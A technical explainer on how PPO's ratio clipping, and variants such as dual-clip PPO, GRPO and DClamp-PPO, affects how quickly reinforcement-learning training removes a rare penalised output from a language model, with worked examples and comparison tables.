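# PPO ratio clipping and the suppression of rare forbidden outputs

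## How PPO lowers the probability of an output

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model acts, receives scores and adjusts. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Developers later applied it and several similar algorithms to language models. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored worse. PPO's best-known component is a clip, which removes the incentive to move an output's probability further in the same direction once it has changed by a set fraction, commonly 20%. The clip is meant to keep training stable, but it may also slow the removal of unwanted outputs.

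Suppose a model, given a certain type of prompt, produces a forbidden completion, such as a command that wipes a customer's database, once in every 1,000 answers. A completion is the whole sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model writes in answer to a prompt. The grader gives the forbidden completion −100 and every ordinary answer 0, and training runs for thousands of rounds. Under the simplest training rule, a score of −100 removes the completion faster than −1 would, with a push a hundred times as strong at the start. But if each round can lower a probability by only about 20%, the size of the penalty might hardly matter.

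### From a score to a change in probability

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state, written π(a | s). For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Sampling means drawing one token from those probabilities, appending it, and repeating until the answer ends. The probability of a completion is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities. A completion that turns up once in 1,000 answers may contain one token with probability 0.001 followed by tokens that are nearly certain, or it may contain ten tokens with probability one half each. Many implementations treat the entire completion as a single action, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The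 example does the same for now.

The grader's score is the reward. Training converts it into the advantage, *A*, which measures how much better or worse an action did than the policy does on average from that state. This is because a reward of 0 is good where the model usually gets −5 and bad where it usually gets 3. In the example, the average reward is 0.001 × (−100) = −0.1, so the forbidden completion has an advantage of −99.9 and each ordinary answer has +0.1. With a penalty of −1, the advantages would be −0.999 and +0.001. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its Spinning Up tutorial on reinforcement learning, shows that subtracting the average reduces the noise in the direction of training without changing the expected direction. Real systems have to estimate the average, and PPO in its original form trains a second network, the critic or value function, to do so.

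The policy gradient turns advantages into changes to the model's weights. For each sampled action, calculus gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase the logarithm of that action's probability. Training multiplies that direction by the advantage, averages over the batch, and takes a small step along the result:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\,A \;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\right]$$

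Here θ stands for the weights and 𝔼 for the average over samples. A positive advantage makes the action more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. The advantage is a multiplier, so one occurrence of the forbidden completion at −99.9 has a hundred times the push of one at −0.999. The penalty acts only through samples, so it does nothing in a batch where the completion never appears, and an output that the model gives once in 1,000 answers appears in few samples.

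### Why PPO needs a ratio

The formula assumes that the samples come from the current model, which is no longer true of the batch after one step. Discarding the batch at that point is correct but wasteful, and Schulman and colleagues counted poor data efficiency among the main faults of the plain method. Taking more steps on the same batch with the same formula is worse. According to OpenAI's chapter, the quantity being minimised has no connection to performance after the first step, and performance usually collapses if training continues.

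PPO corrects for the mismatch by reweighting. It keeps a frozen copy of the model that produced the batch, the old policy, and for every sampled action computes the ratio

$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

If the forbidden completion had probability 0.001 when the old policy wrote it and has 0.0008 now, *r* is 0.8. Multiplying each advantage by its ratio makes a sample count for more if the current model would produce it more often, and for less if the current model would produce it less often. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The objective is then the average of *r* × *A* over the batch, and its link to the policy gradient takes one line of calculus. The gradient of *r* is *r* times the gradient of log π, so each sample contributes

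$$r \, A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

At the old policy, *r* equals 1 and the gradient of the unclipped objective is exactly the policy gradient. As *r* falls, a penalised sample's gradient shrinks but never reaches zero. In the example, the completion scored −100 would have to fall to a hundredth of its old probability before its gradient was as small as the initial gradient from the completion scored −1. Reweighting alone therefore leaves the large penalty with most of its advantage over the small one, but clipping could remove that advantage.

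Training needs such a limit because the reweighted objective is reliable only near the old policy. It corrects for how often the model now takes an action in a given state, but not for the fact that a changed model also reaches different states, some of which the batch barely covers. Without a limit, an optimiser maximising *r* × *A* can keep raising the ratios of a few samples that happened to do well, long after the estimate has become unreliable. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each and a scale on which a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1. With no limit, the average was −0.39, below random, because training on one task (a running cheetah) failed badly. Clipping at 20% gave 0.82, at 10% 0.76 and at 30% 0.70. The policies were small networks with two layers of 64 units, so the results are good evidence that an unlimited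 objective can fail, but weak evidence for any particular limit in a language model.

The reasoning behind such limits is older than PPO. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) started from the fact that a small enough step that improves the reweighted objective also improves true performance, but this doesn't show how large a step is safe. They proved that true performance is at least the reweighted objective minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In practice this penalty made steps very small, so TRPO instead caps the average divergence per update. The set of policies within the cap is the trust region.

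*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the same bound to language models, again replacing the worst case with an average over the batch. Enforcing a hard cap is fairly complicated. PPO instead clips the ratio, which is meant to provide the same restraint and needs only ordinary gradient steps.

### Iterations and epochs

PPO training repeats one cycle, the iteration, many times. A single iteration runs as follows.

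1. The training program copies the current model and freezes the copy. This is the old policy.
2. The old policy answers a batch of prompts, and the program records the probability of every token it sampled.
3. The grader scores the answers and the program converts the scores into advantages. These stay fixed for the rest of the iteration, so the forbidden completion's −99.9 is still −99.9 at the last step, however rare the completion has become by then.
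4. The program takes a first gradient step, usually on a part of the batch. Model and old policy are still identical, every ratio is 1, and the clip has no effect.
5. The program works through the rest of the batch and may then go through all of it again. One full pass is an epoch. The ratios now drift away from 1, and a penalised sample whose ratio has dropped below the clip's lower edge stops pushing its own probability down.
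6. The program discards the batch, and the trained model takes over as the old policy. All ratios return to 1, this time measured from the new probabilities.

Each occurrence of the forbidden completion contributes to one gradient step per epoch, so four epochs give four chances to lower the completion's probability before the batch is discarded. Another chance comes only if the model produces the completion again in a later iteration.

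The number of gradient steps per batch varies between systems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives one to four as common practice for policy-gradient methods. The robotics-style code that accompanies OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a page of the Spinning Up tutorial, allows up to 80 by default, but ends the round early if the policy has moved too far on average. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a language model for mathematics, was trained with a single update after each round of sampling. Every ratio is still 1 at that step, so the clip had no effect and a large advantage kept its full weight.

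The word "epoch" means different things in different PPO code. Spinning Up uses it for a whole round of collecting data and updating, so its setting of 50 epochs means what this report calls 50 iterations. It counts the gradient steps within a round separately.

Language-model pipelines often also keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model. Many add a KL penalty that grows as the policy moves away from this model, whereas the clip measures each change from the most recent old policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many training runs for reasoning switch off the KL penalty.

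Within one PPO iteration, the old policy is fixed. If clipping held the forbidden completion exactly at the edge of the clip range, its probability would fall from 0.001 to 0.0008 and stop there. This would be true whether the advantage was −99.9 or −0.999, provided that both penalties were strong enough to lower the probability that far. Over many iterations, the old policy changes too, so the next iteration in which the completion appears could lower its probability from 0.0008 to 0.00064, and so on. The speed of removal then depends on how much each such iteration lowers the probability and how often the completion still appears for the grader to penalise.

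### The clip in current language-model training

Most of the methods that language-model developers describe in 2025 and 2026 are variants of PPO that keep its ratio and clip. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes PPO's critic but leaves the ratio and clip unchanged. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in the original experiments, and computes advantages using the group's average reward as the baseline. *DeepDiver* (2025), a paper on training models to search the open web, writes out the same clipped objective for GRPO. In *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give 0.2 as the typical clip range for PPO-style objectives in their work with GRPO and its relative DAPO.

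GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of rewards within the group. Such rescaling is common, and it can give a single reward of −100 among zeros the same advantage as a single −1 among zeros. From here on, *A* means the advantage after any rescaling.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a simpler method that also compares answers to the same prompt, works without the clip. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) asks whether GRPO-style training could drop the ratio as well, since many systems make only about four updates per round of sampling and computing the ratio takes memory and time.

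In asynchronous training, the ratios need not start at 1. *COPC* (2026) explains that one copy of the model keeps writing answers while another trains, so the samples come from an out-of-date version and the ratio compares the learner with that version. If the learner has already made a forbidden completion 25% rarer than it was under the stale copy, the completion enters its first gradient step with a ratio of 0.75, already below the lower limit of 0.8 set by a clip range of 0.2.

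## The clipped objective and the floor on a penalised action

Schulman and colleagues defined PPO's objective as an average over samples, in which each sample contributes the smaller of two products:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(r A,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\right]$$

Training tries to maximise *L*, which is the smaller of two products. The first, *rA*, is the reweighted advantage. The second replaces *r* with a clipped ratio, which equals *r* between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and the nearest edge of that range otherwise. With ε = 0.2, a ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.2 and a ratio of 0.5 becomes 0.8. Taking the smaller product makes the objective pessimistic. It ignores changes in the ratio beyond the clip range that would improve the objective, but counts in full those that make it worse.

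### Why only the lower limit matters for a penalty

A penalised action has a negative advantage, so the smaller product is the one with the larger multiplier. Take *A* = −1 and ε = 0.2. At a ratio of 1.5 the products are −1.5 and −1.2, and the objective uses −1.5. At 0.9 both products are −0.9. At 0.7 they are −0.7 and −0.8, and the objective uses −0.8. It would also use −0.8 at a ratio of 0.5 or 0.01. For any negative *A*, then,

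$$\min\big(r A,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big) = \max(r,\ 1-\varepsilon)\,A$$

OpenAI's tutorial gives the same reduction, and its code uses this simpler form. The floor is 1 − ε. The upper limit, 1 + ε, matters only for actions with a positive advantage, whose contribution reduces to min(*r*, 1 + ε)*A*.

Some methods set the two limits separately. In *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, Liu and Chen (2026) ran DAPO, a method related to GRPO, with a lower limit of 0.8 and an upper limit of 1.28. The higher upper limit lets training raise the probability of good tokens further in each iteration, but the floor for penalised tokens stays at 0.8.

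The gradient of a single penalised sample follows directly:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \begin{cases} r\,A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) & \text{if } r > 1-\varepsilon \\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } r < 1-\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

The size of the penalty sets the slope of the objective above the floor, but the position of the floor depends only on ε, because the advantage appears in the upper line and not in the condition that separates the two lines. Above the floor, a penalty of −100 produces a gradient a hundred times as large as a penalty of −1. At a ratio of 0.79, which is below the floor, both gradients are zero.

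### Fading and stopping

Even without a clip, the downward push on a penalised sample weakens in proportion to its ratio. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) examines this weighting for individual tokens in language-model training and finds it appropriate for penalised tokens, since a token that has already become rarer needs less suppression. It criticises PPO only for its treatment of tokens that training should make more probable, because those that have instead become less probable receive the smallest weights.

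A fresh batch would show the same fading, because it would contain fewer occurrences of an output that has become rarer. The push from an unclipped sample therefore shrinks about as much as it would with fresh sampling, whereas a clipped sample below the floor provides no push.

To see the difference, suppose a model has only two actions, comply and refuse, and complying is forbidden. The model has one score for each action, and softmax turns the two scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The comply score minus the refuse score is the log-odds of complying, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of complying. In this example, *p* starts at 0.01, ε is 0.2, and the learning rate multiplied by |*A*| is 0.02. Each step uses the same single occurrence of comply and ignores the small positive advantages of the refusals.

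For a two-action softmax, one gradient step on this sample moves the two scores in opposite directions, each by the learning rate times *rA*(1 − *p*). The log-odds therefore change by twice that, or −0.04 × *r* × (1 − *p*), where *r* is the ratio before the step.

| Step | Ratio before the step | Change in log-odds | *p*(comply) after | Ratio after, with clip | Ratio after, without clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
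| 1 | 1.000 | −0.0396 | 0.00962 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| 2 | 0.962 | −0.0381 | 0.00926 | 0.926 | 0.926 |
| 3 | 0.926 | −0.0367 | 0.00893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| 4 | 0.893 | −0.0354 | 0.00862 | 0.862 | 0.862 |
| 5 | 0.862 | −0.0342 | 0.00833 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 6 | 0.833 | −0.0331 | 0.00806 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 7 | 0.806 | −0.0320 | 0.00781 | 0.781 | 0.781 |
| 8 | 0.781 | 0 | 0.00781 | 0.781 | 0.758 |

Each step moves the log-odds by a little less than 0.04. The seventh step starts with the ratio at 0.806, just above the floor of 0.8, so it has its normal strength and carries the ratio slightly below the floor. From the eighth step on, the sample contributes nothing.

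Without the clip, the ratio after *n* steps is very close to 1/(1 + 0.04*n*). It reaches 0.5 after 25 steps and 0.2 after 100. If the push had not faded, 100 steps would have brought the ratio down to about 0.02. The clipped sample's ratio is still 0.781. Over many steps on one batch, the fading therefore limits the fall in the ratio considerably, but the clip limits it far more.

### Where the size of the penalty still counts

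With a tenth of the penalty, the same example needs about 64 steps to pass the floor. With twice the penalty it needs four, ending at a ratio of 0.754. A much heavier penalty could push the ratio far below the floor in a single step, because the clip depends only on the ratio at the start of the step.

Penalty size also matters if the iteration ends before the ratio reaches the floor. With four epochs, each occurrence contributes four steps. The original penalty lowers the ratio only to 0.862 in those steps, so the clip never takes effect. Doubling the penalty lowers the ratio to 0.754. Raising a weak penalty therefore speeds up removal until the penalty is strong enough to bring the ratio to the floor within the iteration.

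Rescaling the advantages can remove the size of the penalty before the clip applies. verl, ByteDance's open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, applies GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation unless users switch it off. In a group of 64 answers where one is bad and the rest score 0, the bad answer gets an advantage of about −7.9 whether it scores −100 or −1. For advantages from a critic, verl rescales the whole batch to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which also shrinks a large penalty, by an amount that depends on the rest of the batch.

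A fixed stopping point is a property of the clip and not of every method that keeps the policy close to the old one. Schulman and colleagues also tested an objective that has no clip and instead subtracts β times the KL divergence from the old policy, where β is a constant. For a rare penalised action, setting the derivative of that objective to zero gives a resting ratio of roughly

$$r \approx \frac{1}{1 + |A|/\beta}$$

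With β = 1, a penalty of −1 would bring the ratio to about 0.5 and a penalty of −100 to about 0.01, so here the heavier penalty does produce a larger reduction within one iteration.

However, the KL version scored worse on the seven robotics tasks. With fixed values of β, its average scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.72, against 0.82 for clipping at 20%. A variant that adjusted β to keep the divergence near a target scored between 0.68 and 0.74. That adjustment would also weaken the link between the size of a penalty and the drop in the action's probability, because a penalty that moved the policy too far would lead to a larger β in the next iteration. These scores measured how well simulated robots moved, so they don't directly show which method removes rare outputs faster.

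### Other slopes below the floor

Two proposed variants of PPO change the flat part of the objective in opposite directions. *Directional-Clamp PPO* (Karpel, Sabach and colleagues, 2025) compares both with standard PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks. Leaky PPO replaces the flat part with a gentle slope, so that a sample below the floor keeps a fraction of its push, 1% in these experiments. PPO-RB (rollback) reverses the slope, so that once the ratio is below the floor, the objective pushes the probability back up, with 30% of the normal strength on most tasks.

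Under Leaky PPO, once a forbidden output's ratio was below the floor, a penalty of −100 would still push it down about as hard as an unclipped penalty of −1, so the size of the penalty would matter again. Under PPO-RB, a heavier penalty would push the ratio back up towards the floor more strongly, so training would restore some of the forbidden output's probability.

Neither variant was consistently better than PPO in the robotics results. On a hopping robot, PPO averaged 938 at the end of training, PPO-RB 1,006 and Leaky PPO 526. On a two-legged walker, the averages were 3,751, 3,078 and 3,842 respectively. These experiments didn't measure the suppression of a rare action, but they suggest that the flat slope isn't essential to PPO's performance.

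### When the forbidden output has become more probable

A penalised sample's ratio can rise above 1 before it declines, because the same weights determine the probabilities of all outputs, and a step that raises the probability of a good answer can also raise that of a forbidden one. Karpel and colleagues found that in standard PPO, 35% to 37% of samples with a negative advantage had a ratio above 1, depending on which of the paper's two averages one uses. About 6% had a ratio above the upper edge of the clip range. The policies were small networks and the advantages were noisy estimates, so these percentages may not carry over to language models.

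Standard PPO handles the rise well. For a negative advantage the objective is max(*r*, 1 − ε)*A*, which puts no upper limit on the ratio, so the push against the action grows in proportion to the ratio. If the probability of complying in the two-action example had risen from 0.01 to 0.02, the ratio would be 2 and the next step would lower the log-odds by about 0.078, nearly double the first step in the table.

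The missing upper limit also has a cost. A single sample with an enormous ratio can dominate a training step. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, met this problem while training an agent at Tencent for the multiplayer battle game *Honor of Kings*. Their system collected games on a very large number of machines, and many of the games came from versions of the policy that differed considerably from the one in training. If the current policy made an action far more probable than the old version did, and the action had a negative advantage, the product *rA* could become hugely negative and the update destabilising. They therefore put a bound on it. For a negative advantage, their dual-clip objective is

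$$\max\Big(\min\big(r A,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),\ c\,A\Big)$$

where *c* is a constant greater than 1. They set *c* to 3 and ε to 0.2. The expression is the same as clip(*r*, 1 − ε, *c*)*A*, so the push has a lower and an upper cut-off. Between 0.8 and 3 the gradient is that of standard PPO, and above 3 it is zero.

If the old policy gave a forbidden token a probability of 0.01 and other updates have raised it to 0.035, standard PPO would push the probability down 3.5 times as hard as it did at the start. Dual-clip PPO would not push it down at all, although the penalty is unchanged and the token is now more common. The damage is limited if the old policy is replaced soon afterwards, because the ratio then returns to 1 and the token is more likely to appear in the next batch. Asynchronous training offers less protection because a sample from an out-of-date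 copy of the policy can arrive with a ratio already above 3, and the clip then discards its penalty from the first step.

This cut-off can remove the gradient only for outputs that the old policy gave a probability below one third, which include the rare forbidden outputs. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the old probability. A token that had a probability of 0.5 can at most double, so it never reaches the cut-off at 3. A token at 0.01 could rise a hundredfold.

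The original evidence for dual-clip PPO is indirect because Ye and colleagues never compared it with standard PPO. Their finished agent won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches against strong human players and beat five professionals in best-of-five contests, but their experiments removed other components of the system, such as the mechanism for choosing targets. Liu and Chen made the comparison on language models with 4 billion parameters solving competition mathematics problems. With *c* = 3, average accuracy was 34.5%, the same as GRPO without the extra bound. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts was 61.7% with the bound and 59.4% without it. In ordinary training the bound at 3 seems to have little effect, though an average over mathematics problems would not show the effect on one rare token.

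Libraries differ on whether to apply it. The verl maintainers merged dual-clip PPO on 2 April 2025. In verl, *c* defaults to 3 and must be greater than 1, so a user who wants standard PPO has to choose a very large *c*. DI-engine, a general reinforcement-learning library, includes the option but leaves it off by default. So does the small library documented in *Dual-Clip PPO*, which recommends the option only for distributed or asynchronous training. The simplified objective in OpenAI's tutorial has no such bound.

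### Opposite treatments of the same region

*Directional-Clamp PPO* (Karpel and colleagues) and *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (Liu and Chen) both identify PPO's handling of samples with a negative advantage and a raised probability ratio as a weakness. The first paper strengthens the push to lower the action's probability on these samples, while the second removes it.

Karpel and colleagues regard the rise as an error that training should correct quickly. Their objective, DClamp-PPO, behaves like standard PPO until the ratio passes 1 + β, and then multiplies the slope by α. They set α to 3 and β equal to ε. At a ratio of 1.5, a penalised sample is then pushed down 4.5 times as hard as at the start, compared with 1.5 times under standard PPO.

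The share of penalised samples beyond the upper edge fell from about 6.2% to 4.1%, averaged over the seven tasks. Final scores rose by 38% on the hopping robot and by 26% on two other tasks, and changed by less than 3% on the remaining four. However, the total share of penalised samples with a ratio above 1 rose slightly, from 37.3% to 38.4%. Karpel and colleagues suggest that occasional movement in the wrong direction may help exploration, but this would be of little benefit for an output that the model should never produce.

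Liu and Chen address a different problem. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it penalises a good reasoning step if the answer ends up wrong. If the ratio of a token in that step has also risen, the update strongly lowers the probability of a token the model should have kept. Their objective, ABC-GRPO, stops pushing the probability down once the ratio exceeds 1.2, which for penalised tokens is equivalent to dual-clip PPO with *c* = 1.2. It also adds a lower cut-off for tokens with positive advantages.

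In their measurements, only 0.215% of tokens had a ratio above 1.2, but the largest ratio was about 40. Average accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 34.5% under GRPO to 38.3%. Adding only the upper cut-off for penalised tokens raised it to 37.7%, which was most of the gain. The outputs also stayed more varied, with an entropy (a measure of how spread out the model's choices are) of 0.39 compared with 0.036.

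The improvement Liu and Chen report seems to depend on a tight bound. They attribute it to having any finite bound, which does not fit their own results. Dual-clip PPO with a bound of 3 left entropy at 0.032, and loosening their own bound from 1.2 to 1.3 lowered entropy to 0.045. They also tested only two small models from one family, with a single random seed for training.

One worked example in the paper could mislead a reader about what such bounds do. For a token with a ratio of 5 and an advantage of −1, the paper describes the update as −5 under GRPO, −3 under dual-clip PPO and −1.2 under ABC-GRPO. These are values of the objective, but the weights change according to its gradient, which the paper's derivation shows is zero wherever a clip is active. Dual-clip PPO and ABC-GRPO therefore give this token no push, rather than a reduced one.

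The table below compares the variants for a penalised action with ε = 0.2. Each entry is the strength of the push against the action, where 1 is the strength at the start of the iteration. A negative entry means training raises the action's probability.

| Objective | Ratio 0.7 | Ratio 0.9 | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio without a clip | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Standard PPO and GRPO | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 4 |
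| Leaky PPO (1% slope) | 0.007 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 4 |
| PPO-RB (30% rollback) | −0.21 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Dual-clip PPO (*c* = 3) | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0 |
| DClamp-PPO (α = 3, β = 0.2) | 0 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 12 |
| ABC-GRPO | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The disagreement depends on whether the negative advantage is correct. Karpel and colleagues' assumption holds for a forbidden token that the grader has correctly identified, and a developer would want a stronger push against that token. Liu and Chen's concern applies to the harmless tokens around it that share its penalty. The ratio and the advantage alone cannot distinguish these cases. A developer who knows which tokens are forbidden could exempt them from the upper cut-off and keep it for all others, though neither paper tests this.

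### The throttling argument

The case that clipping slows the removal of a forbidden output rests on the lower cut-off, which standard PPO, dual-clip PPO, DClamp-PPO and ABC-GRPO all share:

1. The push from a penalised output's own samples ends once its ratio falls below 1 − ε.
2. The position of this floor depends on ε alone, so a heavier penalty does not lower it.
3. Within an iteration, the output's probability falls no further than the point where that push ends.
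4. Therefore each iteration removes at most a fraction ε of the output's probability, however heavy the penalty.

Premises 1 and 2 follow from the formula. Premise 3 is a claim about how training behaves, and the two-action example slightly violates it because the seventh step ended at 0.781 instead of 0.8.

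## Why probabilities fall past the floor

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the clipped objective only stops rewarding further movement. Qiang Liu's *The Clipping Function in PPO* (2026) likewise notes that the flat part removes an incentive without constraining the ratio. The third premise of the throttling argument instead treats the floor as a limit on how far a probability can fall within one iteration. Some textbooks describe the clip in these less careful terms, including *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), which says that clipping limits how much the policy may change an action's probability relative to the old policy.

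A ratio can pass the floor because a single step is large, because other samples or momentum keep changing the weights, or because probabilities must sum to one. An output missing from the batch has no ratio to clip.

### A single large step

Engstrom et al. (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that the first gradient step of an iteration is the same as a step on the unclipped objective, because the clip is still inactive. The size of that step therefore grows with the penalty.

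In the two-action example, complying started at a probability of 0.01. The table shows the first step under heavier penalties, with everything else unchanged.

| Penalty relative to the original | Change in log-odds | *p*(comply) after one step | Ratio after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0396 | 0.00962 | 0.962 |
| 10 | −0.396 | 0.00675 | 0.675 |
| 30 | −1.19 | 0.00307 | 0.307 |
| 100 | −3.96 | 0.00019 | 0.019 |

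With a penalty 100 times larger, one plain gradient step removes 98% of the probability, and the clip takes effect only from the second step. A penalty about six times the original is enough to push the probability past the floor in one step. Later steps can overshoot in the same way if the ratio is still above 0.8 when they begin.

Practical code rarely takes such plain steps, and several common additions weaken the effect. Engstrom and colleagues list nine additions in OpenAI's standard PPO code for robotics and games. One limits each reward to a preset range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10, which would turn a reward of −100 into −5 or −10.

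Another addition is gradient-norm clipping, which is separate from the ratio clip. It scales down the gradient across all weights if its length exceeds a threshold, here 0.5. Suppose the learning rate in the example is 0.02. A penalty of −1 then gives a gradient of length 1.4, and a penalty of −100 gives one of length 140. Clipping shortens both to 0.5, so both penalties lower the log-odds by 0.014, giving a ratio of 0.986. In a real batch, the limit applies to the combined gradient of all samples, so a heavier penalty still takes a larger share of the step and reduces the other samples' effect on the model.

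Adam, the optimiser in most PPO code, has a similar effect. For each weight it keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and it moves the weight by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. Multiplying every gradient by 100 leaves this quotient unchanged. A single large gradient after many small ones produces a larger step, but the increase is limited. With the usual settings, a new gradient adds 10% of its value to the first average and 0.1% of its square to the second, so the quotient cannot go much above 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2. Once the penalty's gradient dominates both averages, changing the penalty from −100 to −10,000 adds almost nothing to the step.

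Neither addition guarantees a small change in the ratio. Both limit how far the weights move, but small changes to many weights at once can change a probability a lot. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that this dependence on the optimiser is one reason PPO is so sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

### Other samples and momentum

When one sample passes the floor and stops contributing, the rest of the batch continues to change the shared weights, and those changes can lower the clipped sample's probability further. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, stated the condition for this as a theorem. Take a sample whose ratio is already outside the clip range, on the side where the clip is active. If

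$$\langle \nabla_\theta L,\ \nabla_\theta r \rangle\, A > 0$$

then every sufficiently small gradient step on the batch moves the ratio further out. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two gradients point in broadly similar directions and negative when they point in broadly opposite ones. The proof is an application of the chain rule, because the inner product is the rate at which the ratio changes as the weights move along the batch gradient. For a penalised sample *A* is negative, so the condition holds when the batch gradient lowers the ratio.

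Suppose a batch contains two wordings of the command that wipes the customer's database, one below the floor at a ratio of 0.78 and the other above it at 0.9. The gradient from the second wording still lowers that wording's probability, and if the model computes the two in similar ways, the same step lowers the first wording's probability too. A heavier penalty would strengthen this effect. Heavily penalised samples therefore help to suppress similar outputs as long as any of those samples remains above the floor.

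A step that favours other outputs may also raise the clipped sample's probability again. Wang and colleagues checked the condition on about a million samples from simulated control tasks, and it held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. If these percentages refer to clipped samples, as the theorem requires, then in more than half of cases the rest of the batch did not push the ratio further out. The figures show that the leak is common, but they do not measure how much probability a penalised output loses through it, because they combine penalised and rewarded samples and the theorem concerns only the direction of a small step.

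Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Simple Policy Optimization* that, because the clip sets a sample's gradient to zero, the sample does nothing to correct its own ratio when something else moves it out of range. Wang and colleagues addressed this with PPO-RB, whose reversed slope pushes such a ratio back towards the floor. They proved that an infinitely steep reversed slope would keep every ratio within the range at the optimum.

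Momentum can also carry a ratio past the floor, even when no other sample pushes it down. An optimiser with momentum follows a running average of recent gradients, which still includes the penalised sample's earlier gradients after its new ones have become zero. If each step in the two-action example uses 90% of the previous average plus 10% of the new gradient, the ratio falls more slowly at first and passes the floor at step 13 instead of step 7, reaching 0.791. From there the clip sets every new gradient to zero, but the steps shrink by only 10% each time, so the ratio drifts down to about 0.62. Optimisers usually keep their running averages when a new batch arrives, so part of this drift can happen in the next iteration, where the ratio has returned to 1 and the clip does not count the earlier fall.

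### Probabilities that must sum to one

The example so far leaves out the refusals. Suppose a batch of 100 answers contains 99 refusals and one compliant answer with an advantage of −1. If advantages average zero over the batch, each refusal has an advantage of 1/99, or about 0.0101. Training therefore raises the probability of refusing. Because there are only two actions, this lowers the probability of complying by the same amount.

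The upper clip does not stop this, because it takes effect only if the ratio for refusing reaches 1.2. Refusing starts at a probability of 0.99, so its ratio cannot exceed 1.0101. Wang and colleagues note that a limit on the ratio allows an action's probability to change in proportion to its old value, so the limit is strict for rare actions and loose for common ones. Here the clip range would allow complying to lose 0.002 of probability and refusing to gain 0.198, though refusing can gain only 0.01.

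But the refusals push the probability down only weakly. For a two-action softmax, their push equals *p*/(1 − *p*) times the push the complying sample would exert without a clip, where *p* is the old probability of complying. In the example, that is about 1%. After the seventh step, when the ratio is 0.781 and the complying sample no longer contributes, the refusals lower the log-odds by about 0.0003 per step. At that rate, halving the remaining probability would take more than 3,000 more steps on the same batch.

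The refusals' advantages grow with the penalty. If complying has an advantage of −100, each refusal has an advantage of +1.01, and the push that remains below the floor is as strong as an unclipped penalty of −1. The size of the penalty therefore still affects the update through the refusals, even though clipping has removed its effect from the forbidden action's own samples.

#### The exact optimum

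Qiang Liu worked out where these pushes would lead if training continued until the clipped objective could not improve any further. His calculation includes a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the new and the old policy. It measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the KL version of PPO that Schulman and colleagues tested, so the resting points of the two objectives differ. For each action, the optimal ratio is

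$$r^* = \text{Clip}\left(e^{(A-\lambda)/\beta},\ \min\big(1-\varepsilon,\ e^{(A^+-\lambda)/\beta}\big),\ \max\big(1+\varepsilon,\ e^{(A^--\lambda)/\beta}\big)\right)$$

The first term in the bracket is the ratio that the KL penalty alone would produce. The other two are the floor and the ceiling, and both can move. *A* is the action's average advantage, *A*⁺ is the average with negative advantages replaced by zero, and *A*⁻ is the average with positive advantages replaced by zero. The constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Liu calls the clipping "leaky" because the floor drops below 1 − ε when λ is large enough.

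For an output that the grader always penalises, *A*⁺ is zero, so its probability falls past the floor once λ exceeds β × ln(1/(1 − ε)), which is 0.0223 for β = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. λ depends mainly on the advantage of the alternatives. The two cases below use *p* = 0.01.

- **Advantage of −1.** Refusing has an advantage of 0.0101. If complying rests at a ratio of 0.8, refusing has a ratio of 0.992/0.99, or 1.0020, and this requires λ = 0.0101 − 0.1 × ln 1.0020 = 0.0099. That is below 0.0223, so the floor holds and the optimal ratio is 0.8.
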